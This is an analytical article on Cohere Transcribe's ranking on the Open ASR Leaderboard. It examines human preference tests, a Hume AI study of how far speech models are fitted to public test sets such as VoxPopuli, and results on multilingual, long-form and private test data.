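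The two results of 48 percent are close to a draw. Cohere would have needed about 2,400 comparisons in a language to distinguish 48 percent from 50 percent with 95 percent confidence. For the German result, about 260 would have been enough. Cohere hasn't published the number of comparisons, so it is unclear whether German speakers really preferred the rivals.

Cohere says the English evaluation measured preference and the multilingual one measured "ASR accuracy", so the evaluators' instructions may have differed. If so, comparing the 44 percent in German directly with the 61 percent in English would be unreliable.

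### Whether agreement with WER shows a practical gain

Transcribe has the lowest average WER on the leaderboard, and human annotators also preferred it. Cohere takes this consistency as a sign that the improvement carries over from benchmarks to practical use.

The argument is somewhat persuasive because a model tuned narrowly to the leaderboard's test recordings would have no obvious advantage on other audio, judged by people who apply different criteria. The result against Whisper supports it best, since the leaderboard lead is large and the win rate is about as high as you would expect from that lead.

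Word error rate (WER) and the human evaluation agree less closely than Cohere suggests. Granite's WER is almost level with Transcribe's and Whisper's is far worse, yet annotators reportedly favoured Transcribe more heavily over Granite than over Whisper. The two measures may even conflict in German, Spanish and Portuguese. Cohere says that Transcribe matches or beats the best open-source model in each language on the benchmarks it tracks, but its human win rates in these three are below 50 percent. If formatting decided many of the comparisons, Transcribe could have come first on WER because its words were accurate and first with annotators because its text was tidy, without either result confirming the other.

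Cohere could have tested the argument more directly by measuring WER on the recordings that the annotators judged. If the models' WER order matched the annotators' preferences, that would support using WER as a guide to practical quality. If it didn't, the evaluation would still be useful as evidence about things that WER misses.

A later evaluation suggests that the preference for Transcribe doesn't extend to every group of speakers. According to Middle East AI News' *Cohere launches high accuracy Arabic transcription model*, evaluators preferred the Arabic version to the original Transcribe in 77.2 percent of tests on English spoken with an Arabic accent. They preferred the Arabic version to Whisper in 52.6 percent, which the outlet calls roughly on par, so the original Transcribe would probably lose to Whisper on such speech.

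The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to infer one match-up from two others, gives a rough estimate. It assumes that each competitor has a fixed strength, so that the odds multiply:

Odds of Transcribe beating Whisper = (22.8 / 77.2) × (52.6 / 47.4) = 0.33

Odds of 0.33 correspond to a win rate of about 25 percent, compared with the 64 percent reported in March. The estimate could be very wrong, because people's preferences don't always follow such a simple pattern and the evaluators may have used different criteria. Still, the March result may not apply to a company whose callers have strong accents.

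Human evaluation can also favor guessing, as WER does. In a Hacker News discussion of the Cohere launch, a commenter pointed out that a system that guesses at unclear words will sometimes be right and so lower its WER, although marking them as unintelligible may be safer. An annotator who can't make out the word either may well prefer a fluent guess, but in a medical or legal transcript, marking it as unintelligible would often be more useful.

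### What an outside replication would need

Outsiders can repeat the comparison without Cohere's help because they can run Transcribe, Granite and Whisper themselves. They would have to use audio recorded after the models' release, so that none of it was in any model's training data. The audio should include meetings, phone calls, varied accents and stretches without speech. They would also need to publish the clips, the transcripts and the settings for each model, so that others could check that no rival model ran with an unsuitable prompt.

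Several annotators should judge each pair independently while listening to the audio, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. The researchers would report wins, losses and ties separately, and calculate margins by recording rather than by clip.

One way to test the formatting explanation is to show one group of annotators the original transcripts and another group the same transcripts without capitals or punctuation. If Transcribe's win rate against Granite fell from 78 percent to near 50 without formatting, then formatting was the main cause. If it stayed high, Granite was making worse word errors on those recordings. The newer Granite model would allow a second check, because it can write transcripts with or without punctuation depending on the prompt.

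The sample could be fairly small, since researchers would need about 160 independent comparisons per opponent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true win rate of 61 percent. They would need about 780 if the true rate were 55 percent. With 20-second clips from separate recordings, 780 comparisons would use a little over four hours of audio.

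## How far the score reflects fitting to the public test sets

Part of Transcribe's leaderboard score may come from benchmark optimization, which raises a test score by exploiting features of the test rather than by improving transcription. Developers also call this "benchmaxxing". A speech model can learn a test set's spelling, its transcribers' habits and even their mistakes. Learning these lowers the model's WER on that set but doesn't help users transcribe other recordings.

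In August 2026, Lebryk and colleagues at the voice AI company Hume AI published an attempt to measure how far 11 open models, including Transcribe, are fitted to the public test sets. They used recordings where the sound doesn't support the reference transcript, so a model that matches the transcript must be relying on something other than the audio. Transcribe repeated errors in one test set's transcripts more often than the other ten models did. By a rough calculation, this improves its leaderboard average by about 0.1 points, which is more than its lead over Zoom but a small fraction of its lead over Whisper.

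### Errors in VoxPopuli's transcripts

The study focuses on VoxPopuli, the leaderboard's set of European Parliament speeches, because its reference transcripts contain many errors. One transcript begins "Mr President, I have another complaint about this procedure", but the speaker says "Thank you" first. VoxPopuli's transcripts systematically omit this opening "Thank you". The reference for the full sentence has 16 words, so a model that transcribes the speaker perfectly gets two insertion errors and a WER of 12.5 percent.

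Other testers had found the same problem before Transcribe came out. Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), a February update to another speech benchmark, includes hand-corrected transcripts for 628 VoxPopuli clips. Its reviewers restored the missing "Thank you" in this clip and fixed errors such as "third counties" for "third countries".

With the corrected transcripts, the models' error rates on VoxPopuli fell by 3.5 percentage points on average. Whisper Large v3's fell by 5.1, more than the 3.67 points by which it trails Transcribe on the leaderboard's VoxPopuli test. Only Google's Chirp 2 did worse after the correction, by 1.4 points. Artificial Analysis gives no reason, but this could happen if Chirp 2 had been repeating many of the mistakes in the original transcripts.

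### How a panel of models found the errors

Checking every clip by hand would have been slow and expensive, so Lebryk's team used four of the 11 models (Kimi-Audio, Qwen3-ASR-0.6B, Voxtral Mini and Moonshine) to look for errors in the reference transcripts. They picked models with a low phoneme error rate, which measures how far a transcript departs from the sounds of the speech. Software lined up each model's transcript with the reference, and the researchers counted a reference error only where all four models flagged it.

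This produced 1,113 errors on 745 clips:

| Error in the reference transcript | Number | Reference | What the speaker said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 586 | in a position | in a role |
| Missing word | 441 | Mr. President | Thank you Mr. President |
| Added word | 86 | return to the Geneva format | return to Geneva format |

About 40 percent of the VoxPopuli clips have at least one flagged error in their reference transcripts. These errors affect roughly 3 percent of all the words in the transcripts, so a model with a WER below 3 percent on this test set would have to repeat some of them.

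The panel's four models could all make the same mistake, so the researchers compared its findings with Artificial Analysis' corrections where those were available. The human annotators had also corrected 93 percent of the errors that the panel flagged. They had made other changes that the panel missed, but these were mostly to formatting.

A panel member can't repeat an error that it helped to flag, so all four would have scored zero. To avoid this bias, the researchers tested each member on the errors that the other three agreed on.

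### How often each model repeated them

The reference-error acceptance rate is the share of these errors that a model repeats even though the audio contradicts them:

Reference-error acceptance rate = reference errors the model repeats / reference errors tested

A model that always followed the audio would score 0. The table gives each model's rate on the errors the panel flagged and on those human annotators marked. The last column shows the rate on new European Parliament recordings from June 2026, which the researchers collected with VoxPopuli's original procedure after all 11 models had finished training.

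| Model | Panel-flagged errors | Human-marked errors | New recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Boson AI Higgs Audio v3 8B | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
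| Moonshine Streaming | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Mistral Voxtral Mini 3B | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Moonshot Kimi-Audio 7B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The Granite model here is newer and larger than the one in Cohere's launch table, and the Qwen model is smaller.

Transcribe repeated the largest share of both sets of errors. It repeated 253 of the 483 human-marked errors, while Whisper repeated 39 of 514. Every model repeated a larger share of the human-marked errors than of the panel-marked ones, probably because the panel kept only errors obvious enough for four models to catch.

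The six models with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli are also the six with the highest acceptance rates. Every model with a WER of 6.5 percent or more has an acceptance rate of 0.10 or less. Repeating an error in the reference lowers a model's WER, so some link is inevitable. But a split this clear suggests that none of the six ranked so high just by transcribing better.

Transcribe's rate falls from 0.30 to 0.12 on the new recordings, within the range of 0.07 to 0.14 for the five models with low rates on VoxPopuli. Whatever makes Transcribe repeat VoxPopuli's errors therefore has little effect on recent speeches from the same parliament. Phi-4's rate, by contrast, doesn't fall.

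### Numbers that the researchers had silenced

In another test, the researchers silenced a number in a recording and checked whether the model wrote it anyway. They located the number with an alignment program, which estimates when each word starts and ends, and silenced every occurrence of it in the clip with a margin of 0.12 seconds. They excluded the number "one" because it is often easy to guess.

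Wording alone sometimes gives a number away, so even a faithful model will occasionally get one right. The new parliament recordings show how often this happens:

| Model | Silenced numbers recovered, VoxPopuli | Silenced numbers recovered, new recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 0.05 | 0.06 |

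Transcribe recovered more than twice as many on VoxPopuli as any other model, but on the new recordings it was about level with Whisper.

The VoxPopuli figures in this table come from a subset chosen for the comparison. Transcribe's rate was 0.27 on the full set of silenced VoxPopuli numbers and 0.36 on those that were hardest to predict from the text. If Transcribe had been guessing from the wording, its rate should have been lower on the hardest numbers.

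Some clips have both a silenced number and errors in the reference transcript. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird describe one in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, from a speech about the 2011 draft budget. The speaker says "more than one thousand six hundred amendments", but the reference has "more than 1 amendments". Transcribe, Canary Qwen, Phi-4 and Parakeet also wrote "more than 1 amendments", which is ungrammatical and sounds nothing like the recording. The other seven models wrote 1,600 in words or digits. The researchers had also silenced the year, and one of the 11 models still wrote "2011".

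On LibriSpeech, some of the best-scoring models recovered 30 to 40 percent of the silenced numbers. This may be because a language model's training text included the old books read aloud in LibriSpeech, but that explanation is less likely for Transcribe, which isn't built on a language model.

### How much the surrounding sound helps

To separate the influence of sound from that of wording, the study uses a measure called audio lift. It compares the probability that a model gives the correct number in two cases. In one, the model receives the recording with only the number silenced. In the other, the whole recording is silent. The model gets the same text context both times, so any difference must come from the rest of the audio:

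Audio lift = [log P(number | recording with the number silenced) − log P(number | silence)] / characters in the number

The logarithms are natural, and dividing by the number of characters makes short and long numbers comparable. The researchers measured the lift on 115 sentences, first in the original recordings and then in versions read by a speech synthesizer in various voices.

| Voice | Cohere Transcribe | OpenAI Whisper Large v3 |
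|---|---|---|
| Original VoxPopuli recording | 1.52 | 0.70 |
| Synthetic copy of another VoxPopuli test speaker | 1.26 | 0.89 |
| Synthetic copy of a speaker from the new recordings | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Generic synthetic voice | 0.54 | 1.01 |

For a four-character number, a lift of 1.52 means the surrounding audio makes the right answer about 440 times as likely, while a lift of 0.54 means only about nine times as likely. The words are the same in every row, so Transcribe must be using information from the voice or the recording conditions.

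Whisper's lift is higher with a generic synthetic voice than with the original recording. This suggests that synthetic speech does not lower the lift merely by being unnatural.

### Spelling that follows the test set

The remaining test uses words with two spellings that sound identical. VoxPopuli always has "Mr" in its reference transcripts, while LibriSpeech has "Mister". A model with one fixed habit will match one test set and miss the other. The researchers therefore calculated how often a model matched each spelling and took the lower of the two figures:

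Switch rate = the lower of (share matched where the reference has "Mr", share matched where it has "Mister")

A model that always writes "Mr" gets a switch rate of 0, and one that chooses at random gets at most about 0.5. Six of the 11 models scored significantly above 0.5, and some reached roughly 0.9. Whisper, Phi-4 and Voxtral never wrote "Mister".

Switching between "Mr" and "Mister" doesn't improve a leaderboard score, because the normalizer converts both to "mister" before scoring. It matters only as a sign that a model treats recordings from the two test sets differently.

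The researchers ran the same test on "any one" and "anyone", which both occur in LibriSpeech. Eight of the 11 models exceeded 0.5. In a sentence about not shooting "any one", six models used that old-fashioned spelling, as the reference does. Only two used it in a sentence containing the word "camouflage", where the reference has "anyone".

The spelling test is the weakest of the three as evidence of benchmark optimization, because old novels often print "any one" and a model could learn to use that spelling in sentences that sound like an old novel. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Hume paper with a preliminary version of the tests, describes spelling switches as a more widespread but less severe form of optimization.

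### What makes Transcribe repeat an error

A model that repeats a wrong word might have trouble recognizing the right one. To check this, the researchers changed the audio around the error but not the error itself.

| Audio given to the model | Cohere Transcribe | NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | OpenAI Whisper Large v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VoxPopuli clip | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Only the error and about one word on each side | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
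| Full clip with eight seconds of ordinary conversation appended | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Adding unrelated conversation to the end of a VoxPopuli clip cut Transcribe's acceptance rate by four fifths. The clip still contained all of the original parliamentary speech, so the model could evidently recognise most of the words it had been getting wrong. Adding another VoxPopuli clip instead didn't change the rate.

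Poor sound quality had little effect on Transcribe's rate, which was 0.29 with moderate background noise and 0.26 with an echo. Noise almost eliminated the behaviour in Canary Qwen, where the rate fell from 0.22 to 0.03. Developers sometimes build new benchmarks by adding noise to old recordings, and a model like Transcribe could keep its advantage on such a benchmark.

The clip with the missing "Thank you" shows how much the voice matters. Six of the 11 models, including Transcribe, left out the courtesy in the original recording. The researchers then had a speech synthesizer read the full sentence, including "Thank you", in different voices:

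| Recording | Models that left out "Thank you" | Transcribe's opening words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 11 | Mr President |
| Synthetic copy of the same speaker | 5 of 11 | Mr President |
| Synthetic copy of a speaker from the new recordings | 1 of 11 | Thank you, Mr President |

With a generic synthetic voice, all 11 models included the courtesy.

The same happened across a larger group of clips with this omission. Transcribe never wrote the courtesy when given the whole clip, but wrote it 94 percent of the time when given only the opening words. Whisper wrote it every time in both cases. Transcribe is therefore unlikely to drop a "Thank you" from ordinary recordings in this way.

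### Steering the model away from the errors

The researchers also changed Transcribe's behaviour through activation steering, which alters a model's activations, the long lists of numbers its encoder uses to represent each moment of audio. If a pattern in these numbers leads the model to follow VoxPopuli's transcripts, removing that pattern should make the model follow the audio instead.

To find such a pattern, the researchers took 22 of the new parliament clips and made two versions of each. They appended five seconds of VoxPopuli audio to one and five seconds of audiobook speech to the other. They then compared the model's activations for the original part of the clip, which is identical in both versions:

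Steering direction = mean activations with VoxPopuli appended − mean activations with audiobook speech appended

Removing this direction from a single encoder layer lowered Transcribe's acceptance rate on real VoxPopuli clips from 0.30 to 0.04. Of the errors it had been repeating, 88 percent changed to what the speaker had said. Removing a random direction made no difference. Removing the original direction also lowered the share of silenced numbers that Transcribe recovered, from 10 to 5 percent of 157 cases.

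Adding the direction had a weaker effect, raising Transcribe's acceptance rate on generic synthetic voices from 0.02 to 0.07. The pattern is therefore important for the behaviour but produces little of it by itself.

One reason may be that the decoder also contributes. When the researchers replaced the encoder's features for a disputed passage with features computed from that passage alone, words that the reference had wrongly added tended to disappear from the output, but words it had wrongly left out were still missing. The decoder seems to skip those words even though the encoder has represented them correctly.

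Steering also raised the models' WER against VoxPopuli's published transcripts but lowered it by 25 to 40 percent against the panel's corrected transcripts. Because the more accurate output scored worse on the benchmark, this is strong evidence that part of the score on VoxPopuli came from benchmark optimization.

### A rough estimate of the effect on the ranking

The study doesn't calculate how much Transcribe's leaderboard average benefits, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The flagged errors affect about 3 percent of VoxPopuli's words. If Transcribe repeated them only as often as Whisper does, it would lose the following amount:

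Effect on VoxPopuli = 3 percent × (0.30 − 0.02) = about 0.8 percentage points

Effect on the average of eight test sets = 0.8 / 8 = about 0.1 points

This assumes that each repeated error saves the model one word error, and that Whisper's rate is what a faithful model would score. Other baselines give somewhat smaller effects:

| Rate assumed for a faithful Transcribe | Effect on VoxPopuli (points) | Effect on the average (points) |
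|---|---|---|
| 0.02, as for Whisper | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| 0.06, as with conversation appended | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 0.12, as on the new recordings | 0.5 | 0.07 |

All three are larger than Transcribe's lead of 0.05 points over Zoom's Scribe v1. They don't show that Zoom deserved first place, because Zoom's model is closed and the study didn't test it, and it may benefit from the same errors. By this calculation, Zoom would overtake Transcribe only if its acceptance rate were below about 0.17. The tested models with the lowest WERs on VoxPopuli all had acceptance rates of at least 0.18, and Zoom's WER there is even lower than Transcribe's, at 5.37 percent against 5.87. Zoom's acceptance rate could well be in the same range, which would leave Transcribe ahead.

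The other rivals would probably still rank below Transcribe. Canary Qwen repeats errors nearly as often as Transcribe does, so correcting both scores for this would narrow the 0.21-point gap by only about 0.03. If the older Granite behaves like the version in the study, it would gain about 0.04 points on Transcribe, less than half the gap between them. ElevenLabs is 0.41 points behind, too far to catch up even if its model never repeated an error.

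Cohere Transcribe leads Whisper by 2.02 points, about twenty times the estimated effect. On VoxPopuli alone, repeated errors would explain just under a quarter of the gap between the models.

The estimate may be too low, because human reviewers found more to correct than the panel did. Artificial Analysis' corrections lowered Whisper's error rate on VoxPopuli by roughly 5 points. If reference errors add about that much to a faithful model's error rate, and acceptance rates are those for human-marked errors (0.52 for Transcribe and 0.08 for Whisper), the effect would be about 2.2 points on VoxPopuli and 0.3 on the average. This second estimate is less reliable because it combines figures from two projects that used different normalizers. Even with the larger effect, Transcribe would stay well ahead of Whisper, and Zoom would still be the only one of these rivals that might pass it.

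Neither version covers the other seven test sets. The results on silenced numbers and spelling suggest that some models are also fitted to LibriSpeech. LibriSpeech counts twice in the average and is where Transcribe has the lowest error rates in Cohere's launch table. The researchers didn't count errors in LibriSpeech's transcripts, so there is no comparable figure for it.

### Possible causes

Lebryk and colleagues studied how the finished models behave, and say they don't yet fully understand how the behaviour arises in training. They mention several possibilities:

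- Test recordings may have leaked into the training data.
- The model may have memorized particular recordings or transcripts.
- Developers may have compared many versions of a model and kept the one with the best benchmark scores.

Overlap between the speakers in the training and test data, an obvious possible cause, evidently gave the six models with high acceptance rates no advantage. In Hugging Face's copy of VoxPopuli, 40 percent of the speakers in the test set also appear in the training portion. The six models repeated 22 percent of the errors for these speakers and 26 percent for speakers who appear only in the test set.

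A model could also have learned much of this behaviour legitimately, from VoxPopuli's training portion. If the transcripts there also leave out the opening courtesy, a model trained on them would learn to leave it out too. It could associate the omission with the sound of those recordings, which come from the same years and chamber as the test set. That would explain why the behaviour weakens on recordings from 2026 and doesn't depend on the speaker.

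A general habit doesn't explain the silenced numbers as well, because it wouldn't supply a particular year or amount. A model might still have learned some of them from other speeches in the same debates, if those were in its training data. In their July paper, Ayllon and colleagues call the results on silenced words and reference errors evidence of "audio-level memorization". The August study treats memorization as one of several possible explanations.

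The amount of training data may matter too. Most models with high acceptance rates trained on less than a million hours of audio, including Transcribe with half a million, while Qwen3-ASR trained on 40 million. If Cohere used all of the roughly 9,500 hours in the training portions of the leaderboard's datasets, they would make up about 2 percent of Transcribe's training data, compared with only 0.02 percent of Qwen3-ASR's, so a small public dataset could have influenced Transcribe much more than Qwen3-ASR. This is only a correlation across a few models, and the researchers call for further work on it.

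### Cohere's overlap check and Hume's interests

Cohere wrote in its launch post that it "ran audio decontamination checks for test/train overlap". The study doesn't contradict this. Such a check should find copies of test recordings in the training data, but it would not find transcription habits a model learned from VoxPopuli's training portion. It also can't detect whether developers used test scores to choose between versions of a model.

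The post cites Multilingual LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobooks, as an example of the open data Cohere used, but doesn't mention VoxPopuli's training portion. Cohere could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing a full list of its training data and the results of its overlap check. The company doesn't appear to have publicly replied to the study.

Hume AI has a commercial interest in speech benchmarks. It makes voice products and runs its own benchmark, RW-Voice-EQ, which includes a speech recognition test. In *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, Hume offers to evaluate companies' voice models with it. Ayllon and colleagues used the preliminary results to argue that test sets withheld from developers are "not merely desirable but necessary", which is also an argument for benchmarks like Hume's.

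That is a reason to examine the study closely, but not to dismiss it. None of the 11 models is Hume's own, and the company published its code and the models' unedited transcripts, so others can check the results. The human corrections came from Artificial Analysis. It runs a rival benchmark, but it released the corrections a month before Transcribe existed, so it could not have made them with Cohere's model in mind.

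### The leaderboard's "Benchmark fitting" tab

Eric Bezzam, one of the leaderboard's organisers, co-wrote Hume's summary of the study. With the study, the leaderboard gained a tab called "Benchmark fitting", which reports two of the three tests for all models:

- how often a model repeats errors in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts;
- how often it switches spelling to match the reference, across all the public test sets.

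The tab leaves out the test with silenced numbers, where Transcribe stood out most clearly from the other models. If "all models" includes Zoom's closed system, that system's acceptance rate there would help show whether Transcribe's narrow lead depends on repeated errors.

A visitor can now check whether a model with a low WER on VoxPopuli also has a high acceptance rate. Lebryk and colleagues also suggest that developers run such tests during training, to catch the problem before release. But the tests use public recordings, and Artificial Analysis' corrected transcripts are also public. A developer could train a model on those corrections and get a better figure in the new tab without improving the model's transcription of other speech.

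## Results on other speech and the later course of the ranking

Transcribe leads ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 only on the leaderboard's main English table. Scribe v2 does better on five other European languages, on long English recordings and in an independent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Transcribe still beats Whisper on other languages and long recordings, but by less than on the eight English test sets.

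| Test | Cohere Transcribe, WER (%) | ElevenLabs Scribe v2, WER (%) | OpenAI Whisper Large v3, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short English clips (eight test sets) | 5.42 | 5.83 | 7.44 |
| Five other European languages | 3.83 | 2.67 | 4.81 |
| Long English recordings | 9.73 | 7.32 | 11.2 |
| Artificial Analysis' index | 4.6 | 2.2 | 4.1 to 10.1, depending on the host |

Each row uses different recordings, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

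Transcribe also lost first place in the English table during 2026. By 7 December, Cohere had released a more accurate successor, for which it claimed first place only among open-weight models.

### Five other European languages

The leaderboard's multilingual track covers German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. On 27 March 2026, Transcribe was fourth overall and second among open-weight models, according to Srivastav and colleagues. The table shows six of the 13 models they list.

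| Model | Average WER (%) | German | French | Italian | Spanish | Portuguese | RTFx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2.67 | 2.27 | 3.28 | 2.58 | 2.33 | 2.83 | not listed |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 3.23 | 2.34 | 3.74 | 3.94 | 2.34 | 3.63 | not listed |
| Mistral Voxtral Small 24B | 3.70 | 3.01 | 4.13 | 3.91 | 3.04 | 4.40 | 42 |
| Cohere Transcribe | 3.83 | 3.84 | 4.05 | 3.44 | 2.81 | 5.60 | 491 |
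| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 4.81 | 4.26 | 6.36 | 4.69 | 3.65 | 4.96 | 111 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 5.11 | 4.12 | 5.74 | 5.61 | 3.87 | 6.29 | 113 |

Scribe v2 has the lowest error rate in every language, and on average Transcribe makes 43 percent more errors than Scribe v2. Among the open-weight models, Transcribe is the most accurate in French, Italian and Spanish. In German it makes 28 percent more errors than Voxtral Small. In Portuguese four open-weight models, including Whisper, are more accurate than Transcribe.

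These results conflict with Cohere's statement that Transcribe matches or beats the best open-source model in each language, although Cohere limited that statement to the benchmarks it tracks, which may differ from the leaderboard's. The weak scores in German and Portuguese are consistent with the human evaluation, in which annotators preferred the rivals in both languages. In Spanish, however, Transcribe has the lowest error rate of the open-weight models but won only 48 percent of the human comparisons.

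Voxtral Small ranks higher than Transcribe, but it has 24 billion parameters, 12 times as many as Transcribe, and Transcribe is almost 12 times as fast. No model in the multilingual table is both faster and more accurate than Transcribe, so Cohere's claim about the Pareto frontier holds here too.

The published averages give some of the five languages more weight than others. They match a mean of 13 scores, with three each for French, Italian and Spanish and two each for German and Portuguese. This helps Transcribe a little, because Portuguese, its worst language, counts for less. With equal weights, its average would be 3.95 percent and it would still rank fourth.

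All the recordings in this track are of people reading aloud. They come from three collections:

- CoVoST-2, which contains sentences on many subjects;
- FLEURS, which contains sentences from Wikipedia;
- Multilingual LibriSpeech, which contains audiobooks.

Cohere trained Transcribe partly on Multilingual LibriSpeech, which may make that dataset's test recordings easier for the model even if Cohere used only the training portion. A company with Spanish customer calls or German meetings would learn little from the multilingual track about how Transcribe handles spontaneous speech. Besides English, which has its own tracks, the multilingual track omits eight languages that Transcribe supports, including Arabic, Japanese and Polish.

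### Long recordings

The leaderboard's third track uses English recordings longer than 30 seconds, from four collections:

| Collection | Recordings | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| CORAAL | interviews by language researchers | 159 |
| Earnings22 | company earnings calls | 119 |
| Earnings21 | company earnings calls | 39 |
| TED-LIUM | TED talks | 3 |

Transcribe came fifth of the 13 systems that Srivastav and colleagues list, behind four closed services, and first among the open-weight models. The list doesn't include Zoom's, IBM's or Alibaba's systems, so it can't show whether Transcribe would have beaten its closest rivals from the main table.

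| Model | WER on long recordings (%) | RTFx on long recordings | RTFx on short clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 7.32 | not listed | not listed |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 8.34 | not listed | not listed |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | 8.80 | not listed | not listed |
| Rev AI Fusion | 9.54 | not listed | not listed |
| Cohere Transcribe | 9.73 | 418 | 525 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 10.7 | 1,000 | 3,330 |
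| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 11.2 | 16.1 | 418 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 11.2 | 68.6 | 146 |

Transcribe would make 97 errors in a thousand words, compared with 73 for Scribe v2. The mix of recordings probably explains part of this gap. Two of the four collections are earnings calls, and Scribe v2 had lower error rates than Transcribe on short clips from such calls. This track also doesn't include the AMI meetings, which gave Transcribe its lead over Scribe v2 in the main table.

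The way Transcribe handles long audio may also contribute. It processes audio in chunks of at most 35 seconds, so an hour-long call becomes at least 103 clips. If a speaker introduces a colleague by name in the first minute, the model can't use that to recognise the name half an hour later. Srivastav and colleagues don't know why closed services do so much better on long recordings. They suggest that some developers may have trained their models for particular subjects, and add that models also differ in how they split audio, how much they can process at once, and how they treat hesitations and repetitions.

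Transcribe keeps 80 percent of its speed on long recordings, while Whisper loses more than half and Canary Qwen becomes 26 times slower. At these speeds, a thousand hours of long recordings would take Transcribe 2.4 hours of computing and Canary Qwen 62 hours. For an organisation that can't send its interview archive to an outside service, this speed may be a better reason to choose Transcribe than its first place on short clips.

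### The private test sets

On 6 May 2026, the leaderboard's organisers added private test sets with recordings from two companies that sell speech data. Appen provided seven sets and DataoceanAI four, about 30 hours in all. In some sets people read from a script, and in the others they talk freely.

| Accent | Scripted speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| American | 2 sets, 3.9 hours | 3 sets, 12.1 hours |
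| British | 1 set, 2.4 hours | 1 set, 6.0 hours |
| Indian | 1 set, 1.0 hour | 1 set, 1.4 hours |
| Canadian | 1 set, 1.5 hours | none |
| Australian | 1 set, 1.4 hours | none |

A developer can't compute a private score. The organisers run the private tests themselves when they check a model's public results. They publish only averages, because a developer who knew the score on each set could work out which supplier's recordings to imitate. The main average gives each supplier equal weight:

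Private average = (mean of the 7 Appen scores + mean of the 4 DataoceanAI scores) / 2

Each DataoceanAI set therefore counts for 12.5 percent of the total and each Appen set for about 7 percent. Separate averages cover scripted speech, conversation, American accents and other accents.

The comparison between accents has a flaw. Three of the five American sets are conversations, compared with two of the six others, and conversation is usually harder to transcribe. Suppose a model has a WER of 4 percent on every scripted set and 12 percent on every conversation, whatever the accent:

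American average = (2 × 4 + 3 × 12) / 5 = 8.8 percent

Average for other accents = (4 × 4 + 2 × 12) / 6 = 6.7 percent

The model would appear to have more trouble with American speakers than with others, even though accent made no difference. The same effect could hide a real weakness with Indian or Australian speakers.

Hugging Face left the private sets out of the default average, so adding them didn't change Transcribe's official rank. Visitors can include them to see how far each model moves up or down, but the text of the announcement doesn't give Transcribe's private score or change in rank.

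A small difference on the private data would be enough to change the order at the top. If the private average counted as a ninth score alongside the eight public ones, Zoom's Scribe v1 would need to beat Transcribe on it by about 0.4 points to rank higher. IBM's Granite 4.0 would need a margin of about 0.8 points, and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 about 3.2.

Private sets don't remove every unfair advantage. Wei Chu, a researcher at the speech company Olewave, pointed out in a comment on the announcement that Appen and DataoceanAI also sell training data to makers of speech recognition systems. The organisers have asked both companies not to give clients the test recordings. They concede that similar recordings from the same supplier could still help a model, so they wanted more than one supplier and keep these sets out of the default ranking.

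### Exact values and further accents

In December 2026 the leaderboard added a test of whether a transcript preserves details such as email addresses, account numbers and dollar amounts. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes the test's 300 clips of workplace speech, which contain 1,482 such details. The AI company Besimple recorded people for the test because WER penalizes a wrong digit in a member number no more than a missing "the".

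The test's own measure is:

Entity match = values that a reader could recover from the transcript / values marked in the recordings

A language model judges whether each value is recoverable. It accepts different ways of writing the same thing, so a speech recognition model gets credit for a computer command such as "--dry-run" even if it writes the dashes as words, as long as the result is unambiguous.

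Whisper Large v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both have a WER of about 10 percent on these clips, but Whisper preserved 87.3 percent of the values and Parakeet only 78.8 percent. Parakeet lost about 314 values, compared with 188 for Whisper. Whisper is therefore the better choice of the two for a system that takes down phone numbers, even though Parakeet has the lower WER in the leaderboard's main average, at 6.32 percent compared with 7.44.

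Zhong and Bezzam don't give a result for Transcribe, and its average WER can't substitute for one, as the comparison between Whisper and Parakeet shows. Besimple has published the clips, so anyone can run Transcribe on them, but developers can also tune their models to the clips.

The organisers have also added more accents. *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language* (Bezzam, Banga and colleagues) introduced test sets for Indian English and Hindi with 4,888 speakers. Each set has a public and a private part with no speakers in common, so a model can't do well on the private part by recognising voices from the public one. Transcribe doesn't support Hindi, so only the Indian English set applies to it. The organisers added Egyptian and Nigerian English on 6 November 2026, according to Hugging Face's blog.

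Neither addition comes with a published discussion of Transcribe's results. Those results would be useful because the human evaluation of Cohere's Arabic version suggested that the original Transcribe does poorly on English with an Arabic accent. Egyptian English would test this most directly.

### Artificial Analysis' index

Artificial Analysis measures commercial transcription services as customers use them, by sending recordings to each one over the internet. Its index combines three English test sets:

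Index = 0.5 × AgentTalk + 0.25 × corrected VoxPopuli + 0.25 × corrected Earnings22

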